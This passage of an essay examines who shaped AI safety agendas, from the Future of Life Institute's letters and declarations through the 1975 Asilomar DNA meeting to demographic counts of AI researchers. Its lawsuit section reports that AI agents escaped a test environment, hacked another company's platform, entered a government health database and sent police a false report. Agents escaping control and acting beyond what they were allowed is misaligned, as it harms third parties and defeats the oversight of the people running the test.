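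Very few of these signatories had expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, since no company could risk slowing down alone. Others hoped to get regulators to act faster or the public to pay attention. Not all of them agreed with the letter, and one had not read all of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but signed because the prominent names made the letter likely to have an effect.

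Extinction was the main worry for only a few. Struckman and Kupiec give no exact number, but report that a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. James Koppel, a software engineer, was an exception, and argued that a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. The others talked far more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, who earned very little and got no psychological support despite looking at traumatic material all day. Two months earlier, Gebru and her co-authors had said that such workers should have a say.

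So at least some signatories shared the critics' concerns, but nobody could tell this from the letter, because their signatures counted as support for a text they had not helped to write. The Asilomar survey had the same problem. It was a mistake for critics to infer the signatories' beliefs from FLI's text, or for anyone to cite the signatures as proof that thousands of experts feared extinction.

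The study shows that signatories had varied motives, but it can't show how common each one was among the other 31,000 or so. It had, in its own words, "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of the people contacted contributed, and people with publicly available addresses are more likely to be academics than executives. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves after a month of criticism in the press. Contributors also approved how the paper presented them, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to tidy up their reasons.

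### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

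The range of signatories was new. Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, in the magazine Futurism, lists the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Meghan, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety, which organised its own 2023 statement on extinction, counts five Nobel laureates and calls this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. It is therefore harder to argue that the industry was setting the terms of its own regulation with this statement.

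Neither account suggests that the new signatories helped write the statement. Both present it as FLI's, with Bannon and the friar in the same position as the signatories of 2023. Its brevity probably made the broad support possible, since each additional sentence would have given somebody a reason to refuse. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball complained that it did not explain how a prohibition would work. Scott Siskind, the blogger who had described the arguments at the Asilomar tables, defended it, arguing that agreement comes first and can motivate people to work out the details. Harrison Dupré objected that the statement does not mention the harm that ordinary chatbots and image generators already do, an objection close to that of Gebru and her colleagues.

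The second condition gave the public a role, which none of the 23 Asilomar principles did. If the public did not agree, the prohibition would stay in force even after scientists were satisfied. But FLI did not say which public it meant or how anyone would measure its consent. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre. "We did — and they think it's unacceptable." FLI had asked by commissioning a poll of Americans, about 64% of whom thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable. The poll is much better evidence of public opinion than a list of signatures, but Americans make up only about 4% of humanity.

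### Unions and churches in New Orleans

In January 2026, FLI convened about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans to agree on a new set of principles. In *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge, Nguyen (2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside trade union representatives and progressive organisers. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, had noticed that corporate interests tended to dominate other conferences because of their size and money.

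The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles published in March. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed it. Meredith Whittaker, who had been at Asilomar, and Vardi also endorsed it. The list of endorsing organisations is long, but it includes personal websites and repeats several small companies. At least 15 of the individual endorsers work for FLI.

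Some of the new participants did help write this document. Hardin (2026) says in FLI's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, that the coalition wrote it over several in-person workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, could not attend the meeting but told Nguyen that she had been involved in the drafting. Participants voted on the principles, and the least popular one received 94% approval.

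The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still wrote much of the declaration. Its working page for the text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, labels the preamble "Draft Preamble by FLI", and the final preamble keeps the draft's wording. The principle on superintelligence repeats the two conditions from October 2025 almost word for word. Other principles come from Asilomar, although Aguirre told Nguyen that the declaration was not an attempt to redo the Asilomar principles. "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems" was part of the sixteenth principle in 2017, and the principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm was the seventh.

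The New Orleans meeting is still the closest thing to a second Asilomar with different guests. FLI hosted both and gave the guests a similar task, and the new list covers subjects that the old one lacked. Seven principles concern children, families, addiction and chatbots that pretend to be human. Six are against concentrated power, and one would make some executives criminally liable. Teachers and pastors may plausibly have put children on the agenda, since Weingarten says her union already had its own guardrails for AI in schools. But in the nine years between the meetings, parents had begun to blame chatbots for their children's deaths, so the 2017 guests might have raised the subject too if they had met again. FLI also chose whom to invite, so it could have picked people for the concerns they were likely to bring.

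The three FLI texts can also be compared with the present harms that critics named in 2023.

| Harm | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited data workers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Data taken to train models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Rights over personal data, including in training sets |
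| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | Not mentioned | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Concentrated power | One line on "unelected tech leaders" | Not mentioned | Six principles |
| Racist and sexist bias | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The declaration covers more of the critics' concerns than FLI's earlier texts, but it still does not mention discrimination. This may partly reflect who took part, since the endorsing organisations do not include the American Civil Liberties Union or Human Rights Watch, the two rights groups that attended Asilomar. Leaving discrimination out may also have been necessary to get both Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America to sign. They would be unlikely to agree on racial bias, and a coalition that depends on near-unanimity tends to leave such subjects out, much as happened under the 90% rule in 2017. Javorsky recalled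 people in New Orleans repeating that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right, though people who suffer from one of those issues might not see debating it as a luxury.

The New Orleans meeting was more closed than Asilomar in one respect. FLI published the names of its Asilomar guests in 2017, but the New Orleans list remains private, and guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room. Secrecy may have been necessary to get political enemies to attend, but it prevents outsiders from counting the guests as they can for Asilomar.

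Javorsky accepted that civil society groups gathered in a room might wrongly think they were representative, and said that FLI had therefore tested the principles in a poll. According to Nguyen, between 69% and 80% of respondents supported the statements. This shows that the principles are popular, but respondents were polled on a finished list, so the results can't show what they would have put on it. FLI later held an assembly in Washington for more than 650 leaders and campaigners and is spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, so the movement depends on FLI's money as well as its guests' convictions.

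### Coalitions outside FLI

Other groups have tried similar alliances. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* described a March 2026 meeting in New York where Humans First, whose senior fellow Joe Allen had been in New Orleans, brought together nearly 75 conservatives and progressives. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that the experiment had ended a month later, and raised the possibility that effective altruists had launched the group with conservatives as its public face. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the meeting's organisers, is listed under the Center for AI Safety among the Pro-Human Declaration's endorsers. His listing links the meeting to AI safety but doesn't prove that anyone was a front.

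The civil rights groups missing from FLI's coalition had their own alliance. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation on the ethics side, helped to lead a joint statement called the People's AI Action Plan. The coalition behind it included the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Employment Law Project, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and Memphis Community Against Pollution. Amba Kak, the institute's co-director, summed up their questions to the government as "What about our jobs, our air, water, our children?" Both coalitions listed children among their concerns, but only this one listed air and water. The two had little overlap in membership, though the Economic Security Project joined both.

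The Next Web (2026) reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, sits on the board of RAISE US, a company-funded group concerned with AI and work. Unlike someone who only signs a letter, a board member can normally vote on what the organisation does. RAISE US uses money from philanthropies, not companies, for its policy research, in the hope of keeping its recommendations independent.

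### The 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The first three had endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration eight months earlier, as had the legal organisation of Tyler Whitmer, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Neither FLI nor any union or church is a plaintiff.

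Their case rests on California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health and enjoyment. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they also say the companies' work has forced them to divert resources from other projects. This injury is modest, but it gives the groups an interest of their own in the case.

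Groups from outside FLI clearly wrote the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), but it relies heavily on the words of the people they are suing. The plaintiffs quote OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Musk on "civilization destruction". "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they add. A critic of FLI could say that consumer groups have now adopted an agenda first set by technology executives. But quoting a defendant's own admissions is also a shrewd legal tactic, and groups can use an argument in court without having taken their priorities from it.

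The plaintiffs also had new evidence. They describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. Other agents got into an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. These incidents make it difficult to regard loss of control as an imaginary risk. But Gebru and her co-authors also argued that the builders of AI, not the machines, should be held responsible for the damage, which is what the plaintiffs are asking for.

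State governments have gone to court too, and they have a better claim to act for the public, because voters elect most state attorneys general and can remove them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued in October, seeking to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, but he did not say the request had caused the pause. The pause is close to what FLI had asked for in its 2023 letter, although FLI wanted a joint and verifiable pause, not one by a single company.

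## The 1975 Asilomar meeting as a historical comparison

FLI held its 2017 conference at Asilomar, where geneticists had met in February 1975 to decide whether they could safely resume research that they had agreed to stop. Admirers of the earlier meeting cite it as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, while critics see it as the start of a bad habit of leaving the public out. A year later, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to examine the same research, which allows an unusual comparison between review by scientists and review by residents.

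### The moratorium and the meeting

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack called Berg to object that it would put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it issued its rules for this research, so he is well informed but not neutral.

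Splicing DNA soon became much easier. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would have made bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

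Berg chose the guests himself. Apart from the journalists, Fredrickson lists 144 people, nearly all scientists. Judging by first names, only about six were women, compared with 28 of the 149 people in FLI's booklet. This supports Stilgoe's (2023) view that the 2017 meeting was more inclusive. But five of the geneticists in 1975 came from the Soviet Union, during the Cold War, whereas the 2017 guests realised they had no contacts among Russian AI researchers. Sixteen journalists attended in 1975 on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

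Dworkin (1978), one of four lawyers present, describes the last morning with some astonishment in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*. The organisers had spent the night writing a statement of about 2,500 words, which they handed out at 8:30 and wanted approved by noon. People proposed amendments so quickly that it was hard to write them down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Lederberg and James Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter. The guests at the 2017 meeting, who voted on each principle in a survey, had more control over their text.

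The geneticists agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Physical precautions included four levels of laboratory security. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner also pressed hard for biological precautions, in which researchers would use weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive if they escaped. The geneticists thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. An NIH committee adopted the statement the day after the meeting ended, as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding, and the NIH released full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

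### What the geneticists left out

For three days the participants talked almost entirely about science. Dworkin recalls that when someone raised public policy, those running the session ignored the question or put it off until Wednesday night, when three of the lawyers had 20 minutes each. Science for the People, a campaigning group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter saying that their profession was not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. According to Dworkin, the organisers had invited their opponents, who may have stayed away to avoid lending legitimacy to a decision they could not prevent.

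The meeting also left out biological weapons, gene therapy, genetic screening and the environmental effects of modified crops. Berg (2004) replies in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that these possibilities were still far off. The group had three days and had to decide whether experiments that people were already planning might endanger health. Other issues could wait until they became "imminent and estimable". Blue and Hogan report that Berg attributed the meeting's success to this focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address.

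This defence works well for gene therapy and crops, but less well for weapons. The 1974 letter was about making bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, both of which have obvious military uses. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* describes the threat of biological weapons as one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting. The narrow scope also suited the scientists. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", and Dworkin heard repeated warnings at the meeting against outside control.

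The few outsiders who got in had a surprisingly large effect. On Wednesday night Dworkin told the scientists that they could be liable if their work injured anybody. Lawyers would have found this obvious, but the scientists were shocked, and several of those who wrote the statement told him the next day that the legal session had strongly influenced it. Such direct testimony that the makeup of a meeting changed its result is rare, although it comes from one of the lawyers. The outsiders made the scientists more cautious by frightening them about lawsuits, but did not get them to consider wider questions.

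Even some kinds of scientist were missing. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked members of one drafting panel whether they had experience with bacteria that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute regretted that no ecologists were there.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that the scientists were making public policy "in private". That was an exaggeration, since sixteen reporters were in the room, but nobody outside could respond until the meeting was over. Blue and Hogan summarise several later critics. Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science, argues that a democracy should begin with a shared idea of the public good, and that the people who stand to profit from a technology should not be the only ones to shape it. He and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard have called for new global institutions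 to bring in more diverse views. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, considers such meetings a missed opportunity to deal with social concerns democratically.

Berg and these critics disagree mostly about what the meeting was deciding. Microbiologists are the right people to judge whether a bacterium can survive outside a laboratory, but not how much risk the laboratory's neighbours should bear or whether anyone should make the bacterium at all. The research resumed once the geneticists had agreed on safety rules, so in practice they settled those last two questions as well. Dworkin thought it unfair to condemn people who had stopped their own work and invited the press to watch. But he still concluded that scientists should not govern science, because others could always accuse them of being foxes guarding the chicken coop and they would have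 no way to disprove it.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the second-highest level of physical containment. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. They began on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Residents picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it. The council also set up a board to study the matter.

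In a memo to the council, the City of Cambridge (1976) explained how it had chosen the board's members. The city manager, James Sullivan, decided against mixing supporters and opponents, because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because they were the ones who disagreed and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and were still undecided. Instead, he approached residents from different walks of life and parts of the city. Those who agreed included a nun who worked as secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a community activist and a businessman who had been mayor.

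The board was only partly a lay body. One member was a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and the first chairman was the city's health commissioner, though no member did biological research. Sullivan picked the members personally, so they were not a representative sample of Cambridge.

The members met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They could also hire scientific consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans. They spent far more time on the subject than the geneticists had in their three and a half days, though they also had much more to learn.

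The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH's guidelines, with some additions. The council rejected Vellucci's proposed total ban and then passed the board's rules on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none, with Vellucci voting in favour.

The additions appear in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), and several concern laboratory workers. Institutions had to give all staff safety training, investigate any unusual illness among them, and do their best to check whether bacteria from the experiments were living in workers' intestines. Each institution's biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one community member with no ties to the institution. Experiments at the P3 containment level had to use specially weakened bacteria, and the city banned anything that needed stricter containment.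 The ordinance covered every laboratory in Cambridge, whether or not it had federal money, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close them down.

The residents largely agreed with the scientists that the research was safe enough to continue, but disagreed about who should oversee it. Not all of their additions were original. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who had become chairman, told Dalton in *DNA, Eventually* that they came from other groups' reports, and that the rule on weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought that rule was stricter than P3 experiments needed. But both he and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board. Wald said it had "exercised sober judgement".

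The experience suggests that lay people can handle a technical dispute if they have enough time and help. It's weaker evidence that they would have set a different agenda, because the city asked them only whether the research might harm public health in Cambridge, and they started from guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told the Crimson that people in the Cambridge debate "completely ignored" bioterrorism, a subject the geneticists at Asilomar had also left out.

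Councillor Barbara Ackerman told Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that if scientists could not do the work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. But the rules did not drive the industry away. Biotechnology companies moved to Cambridge, including Biogen, which opened there in 1983, and about 130 firms now hold permits for biological research in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee that enforces the rules, says the city's experience of oversight was part of the appeal. He has an interest in thinking so, and companies also had good reason to be near Harvard and MIT.

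### The meetings of 2000 and 2025

Alexander Capron, another of the four lawyers, organised a follow-up in 2000 to ask whether the 1975 meeting was still a useful model. Many of the original organisers attended, along with philosophers, historians, ethicists and government officials. Blue and Hogan report that the participants thought the model was no longer suitable. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and the disputes over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about safety did not answer people's commercial and ethical objections. By then, scientists also had too much money at stake to regulate themselves credibly.

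Berg, the Asilomar model's leading defender, came to agree with its critics that it would not work for most current controversies, though he regarded the 1975 meeting as a success and they did not. He wrote in 2004 that a similar meeting on stem cells or genetically modified crops would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation" because of economic self-interest and nearly irreconcilable religious and ethical differences. He thought only ordinary politics and majority rule could produce a compromise on such subjects.

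Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute organised a meeting of some 300 people at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists biological weapons, AI and the release of modified organisms outside laboratories among the subjects, so the organisers put back some of the subjects Berg had left out. Artists and members of civil society groups attended, along with researchers, officials and people from industry. Drew Endy of Stanford told Connecticut Public (2025) that the organisers had deliberately brought in a group of younger people from all over the world.

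This wider invitation did not satisfy everyone. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes agricultural biotechnology, felt privileged to be "among the few Africans" there. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetic modification, found the meeting's stated aims appealing but pointed out that private companies, which had played little part in the field in 1975, were now present throughout it and had many financial demands. The same month, Parthasarathy spoke at another scientific conference, in a session on the 1975 meeting and who gets to take part in discussions of AI, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025).

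### How far the comparison holds for AI

The geneticists stopped work before they met, so they had to agree on something before they could comfortably resume their experiments. FLI held its meeting in 2017 and did not ask for a pause until 2023, so its guests would have lost very little by failing to agree. The geneticists who signed the 1974 letter were also giving up work of their own, while FLI had no laboratory and was asking other people to stop. The NIH could turn the geneticists' statement into rules within a day because it paid for much of the research. No public funder has that kind of power over the companies that train the largest AI models.

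Commercial interest was much weaker in 1975. Only six of the 144 people on Fredrickson's list worked for companies or for research institutes with company names, compared with 43 of 149 in 2017, not counting OpenAI. Blue and Hogan are right about this contrast, but not all the geneticists were disinterested. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both spoke at the meeting, later received the first biotechnology patent for their method of cloning genes. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces controversies over public health and commerce to the prospect of gene cloning in the 1970s.

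Nobody knew in 1975 how dangerous recombinant DNA was. Reassuring evidence arrived quickly, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. Berg wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Fredrickson warns against judging the meeting by this record, since the participants could not have known it. The record is also a poor guide to AI, where the evidence on loss of control has become more worrying. Loss of control was a hypothetical danger in 2017, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Researchers had already documented biased software by 2017, so Berg's case for leaving out distant problems does not justify the omission of discrimination from FLI's principles.

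Cambridge could regulate Harvard's experiments because the laboratory was inside the city, but it would have no power over an AI model that a company trained in another state, even if everyone in Cambridge used it. The residents' additions would be easier to copy, since an AI company could put technicians and a member of the public on its safety committee.

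## Counts of who does the research, who is quoted and who pays

FLI chose its own guests and wrote its own letters, so the people around it don't reliably represent the rest of the field. Other researchers have counted much larger groups: experts on AI risk, paper authors, guideline writers and the people journalists quote.

### A panel of 272 experts

In late 2025 a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to compare 24 risks from AI. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

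The experts came from 37 countries, but 167 of the 211 who gave a region (79%) were in North America or Europe. Another 17 were in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Even if all 61 people who gave no region lived elsewhere, North America and Europe would account for 61% of the panel. Women made up 26%. Companies had a smaller presence than at Asilomar. More than two thirds of those who named an employer worked for universities or other research organisations, and only nine people worked for leading AI companies.

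The team recruited participants by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, and by asking participants to nominate colleagues. These two methods led to 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys. The other participants put themselves forward through a public form or heard about the study through professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those appeals and did not respond.

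All of these methods except the public form favour people who already know someone in the field. Oceania, with about half a percent of the world's population, supplied 7% of the panel, most likely because several of the researchers work in Queensland. The public form was open to outsiders, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

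Participants also needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. This is a sensible test of expertise, but it excludes people whose only experience of AI is of being harmed by it, such as someone who lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm. The experts judged that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

It is harder to tell whether the panel's makeup affected its priorities. The list of risks came from an earlier review of 74 published frameworks, so other people had set much of the agenda before the panel began. When the experts picked their three greatest concerns, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), concentrated power (24%), and disinformation and influence (22%). Concentrated power is one of the AI ethics community's main complaints, so this mostly Western panel did not choose only AI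 safety concerns.

The ranking may have depended more on the scoring scale than on who was on the panel. In the study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, which for discrimination was "systemic oppression at global scale". Saeri and colleagues concede that such thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social change. A panel with more Africans might have ranked the risks similarly on the same scale. The study cannot settle this, because two people are far too few to show how African experts would rank the risks.

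### Women in AI safety and in AI generally

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* covers applicants to its fellowship for newcomers to AI safety, which places about 120 people at a time with experienced safety researchers. Among applicants who gave their gender, the share of women rose from 24% in the seventh cohort to 31% in the tenth, which ran in the summer of 2026.

Over those four cohorts, 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women met the mentors' standard, so the imbalance arises mostly when people decide whether to apply. Applications from women have risen, but women's share of successful applicants has not yet followed. It was 30% in the seventh cohort and 28% in the tenth, though those cohorts had only 47 and 107 successful applicants. Applicants are also newcomers, and people with established jobs in the field may be more heavily male.

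*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the gender of the AI researchers it surveyed, and Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, estimates the gender makeup of the whole AI workforce. Fortune (2025) reported on 140 of the best-funded AI companies headquartered in California, more than 40% of which had no women on their boards.

| Group | Share who were women |
|---|---|
| AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 10% |
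| Board members of well-funded Californian AI companies | 15% |
| Asilomar guests, 2017 | 19% |
| Global AI workforce | 22% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | 26% |
| MATS applicants, 2026 | 31% |

The groups that study AI's risks appear to be somewhat less male than those that build AI or run AI companies. Critics are right that the safety community has few women, but this is not unusual within AI. These figures don't show whether having more women would have changed what the community studies. Finding out would require comparing the priorities of men and women with similar jobs and training.

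### Whether AI ethics is more representative

Many of FLI's critics come from AI ethics, so that field should be counted too. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal, examined 692 papers on bias and fairness in AI for *Whose fairness?* (2026). The first author worked in the United States on 337 of the papers (49%). India contributed more than any other country in the underrepresented regions, but it had only 20 first-authored papers.

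The American share was highest, at 58%, in the branch that develops general definitions of fairness and methods for reducing bias. This matters because researchers in medicine, language technology and other areas borrow those definitions. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of eye contact, which many people in Western countries read as confidence but some in Japan consider disrespectful. Software that scores job interviews could pass an American test of fairness and still give lower scores to Japanese applicants who avoid eye contact out of politeness.

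AI ethics research is not much more international than machine learning as a whole. Of the bias papers, 56% had at least one author working in the United States. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, found that the figure was 65% for the 1,898 papers at the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Only three of the NeurIPS papers had an author in Africa. Bias research was less American, but it also included less work from China, the biggest country outside the West, where authors contributed to 9% of the bias papers and 16% of the NeurIPS papers.

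Machine learning research has become less concentrated in rich countries since 2018, but poorer countries still produce very little of it. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, increased their share of papers at three leading conferences from 7% in 2018 to 26% in 2025, according to *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025). The share from low- and lower-middle-income countries, where nearly half of humanity lives, rose from 0.7% to 1.1%.

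Some of the research that seems to be missing may exist but not have been counted. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also found few first authors in the Global Majority (Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), and warned that databases may not systematically include publications from there. Shrestha and colleagues relied heavily on such databases. Even so, researchers elsewhere are unlikely to read or cite work they cannot find, so the people who wrote it have little influence on the field's agenda. The counts of papers also record where authors work, not their sex or race, and AI ethics might be more representative by those measures.

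The people whom AI ethics researchers study are even more geographically concentrated than the researchers. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) covers papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Of the 128 papers whose participants' countries could be identified, 84% used only Western participants and 63% used only Americans. A more recent review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), covers 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly, and only nine of them included participants from Asia.

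Septiandri and colleagues found that FAccT papers relied on Western participants more than papers at a large conference on human-computer interaction did. They found no evidence that the authors' countries explained the difference. This was a partial test of the idea that Western authors study Western people because they are Western themselves.

FAccT papers probably rely on Western participants partly because their data is convenient to use. Researchers reuse the same public datasets, and one set of records on 1,000 Germans appeared in 13 papers. A researcher in Nairobi who downloads the standard data will also be studying Germans and Americans. FAccT could therefore attract many more African authors and still publish little about Africa, unless somebody paid to collect new data there.

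AI ethics is itself narrow, so FLI probably could not have represented the world simply by inviting more scholars from that field. Most of the five absent scholars whom Blue and Hogan name worked in the United States. This narrowness does not invalidate the field's criticisms of Asilomar.

### How separate the two communities are

The Delphi team asked participants to nominate colleagues, and colleagues tend to come from the same community. Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety researcher were with another safety researcher, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher were with another ethics researcher. Fewer than one paper in ten used the vocabulary of both fields.

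The separation between the two fields is real but incomplete. Roytburg and Miller classified researchers by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. This is a generous test, since an ethics researcher could pass it with a single safety term, but the result suggests that many researchers have at least some interest in the other field's subjects.

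Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Chains of up to five steps linked 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 21.5%, so the division between the fields makes contact harder but does not come close to preventing it.

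They put more weight on the finding that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the two fields. A few prolific people connect everybody in this network, as they probably do in most sciences.

These results help explain how an organiser could leave out half the subject without meaning to. A safety researcher who invites past collaborators, and asks them whom else to invite, will mostly get more safety researchers. But the figures can't show whether the division causes the disagreement over priorities or results from it. The disagreement may come first, because people who worry about biased hiring software have good reason to write papers together.

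### Where the guidelines come from

In the best-known count, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 documents, more than a third of them from the United States and Britain. African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues collected 200 documents for *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), and about two thirds came from North America and Western Europe. Both teams could search in only a few languages, so they may have missed some guidelines from other regions.

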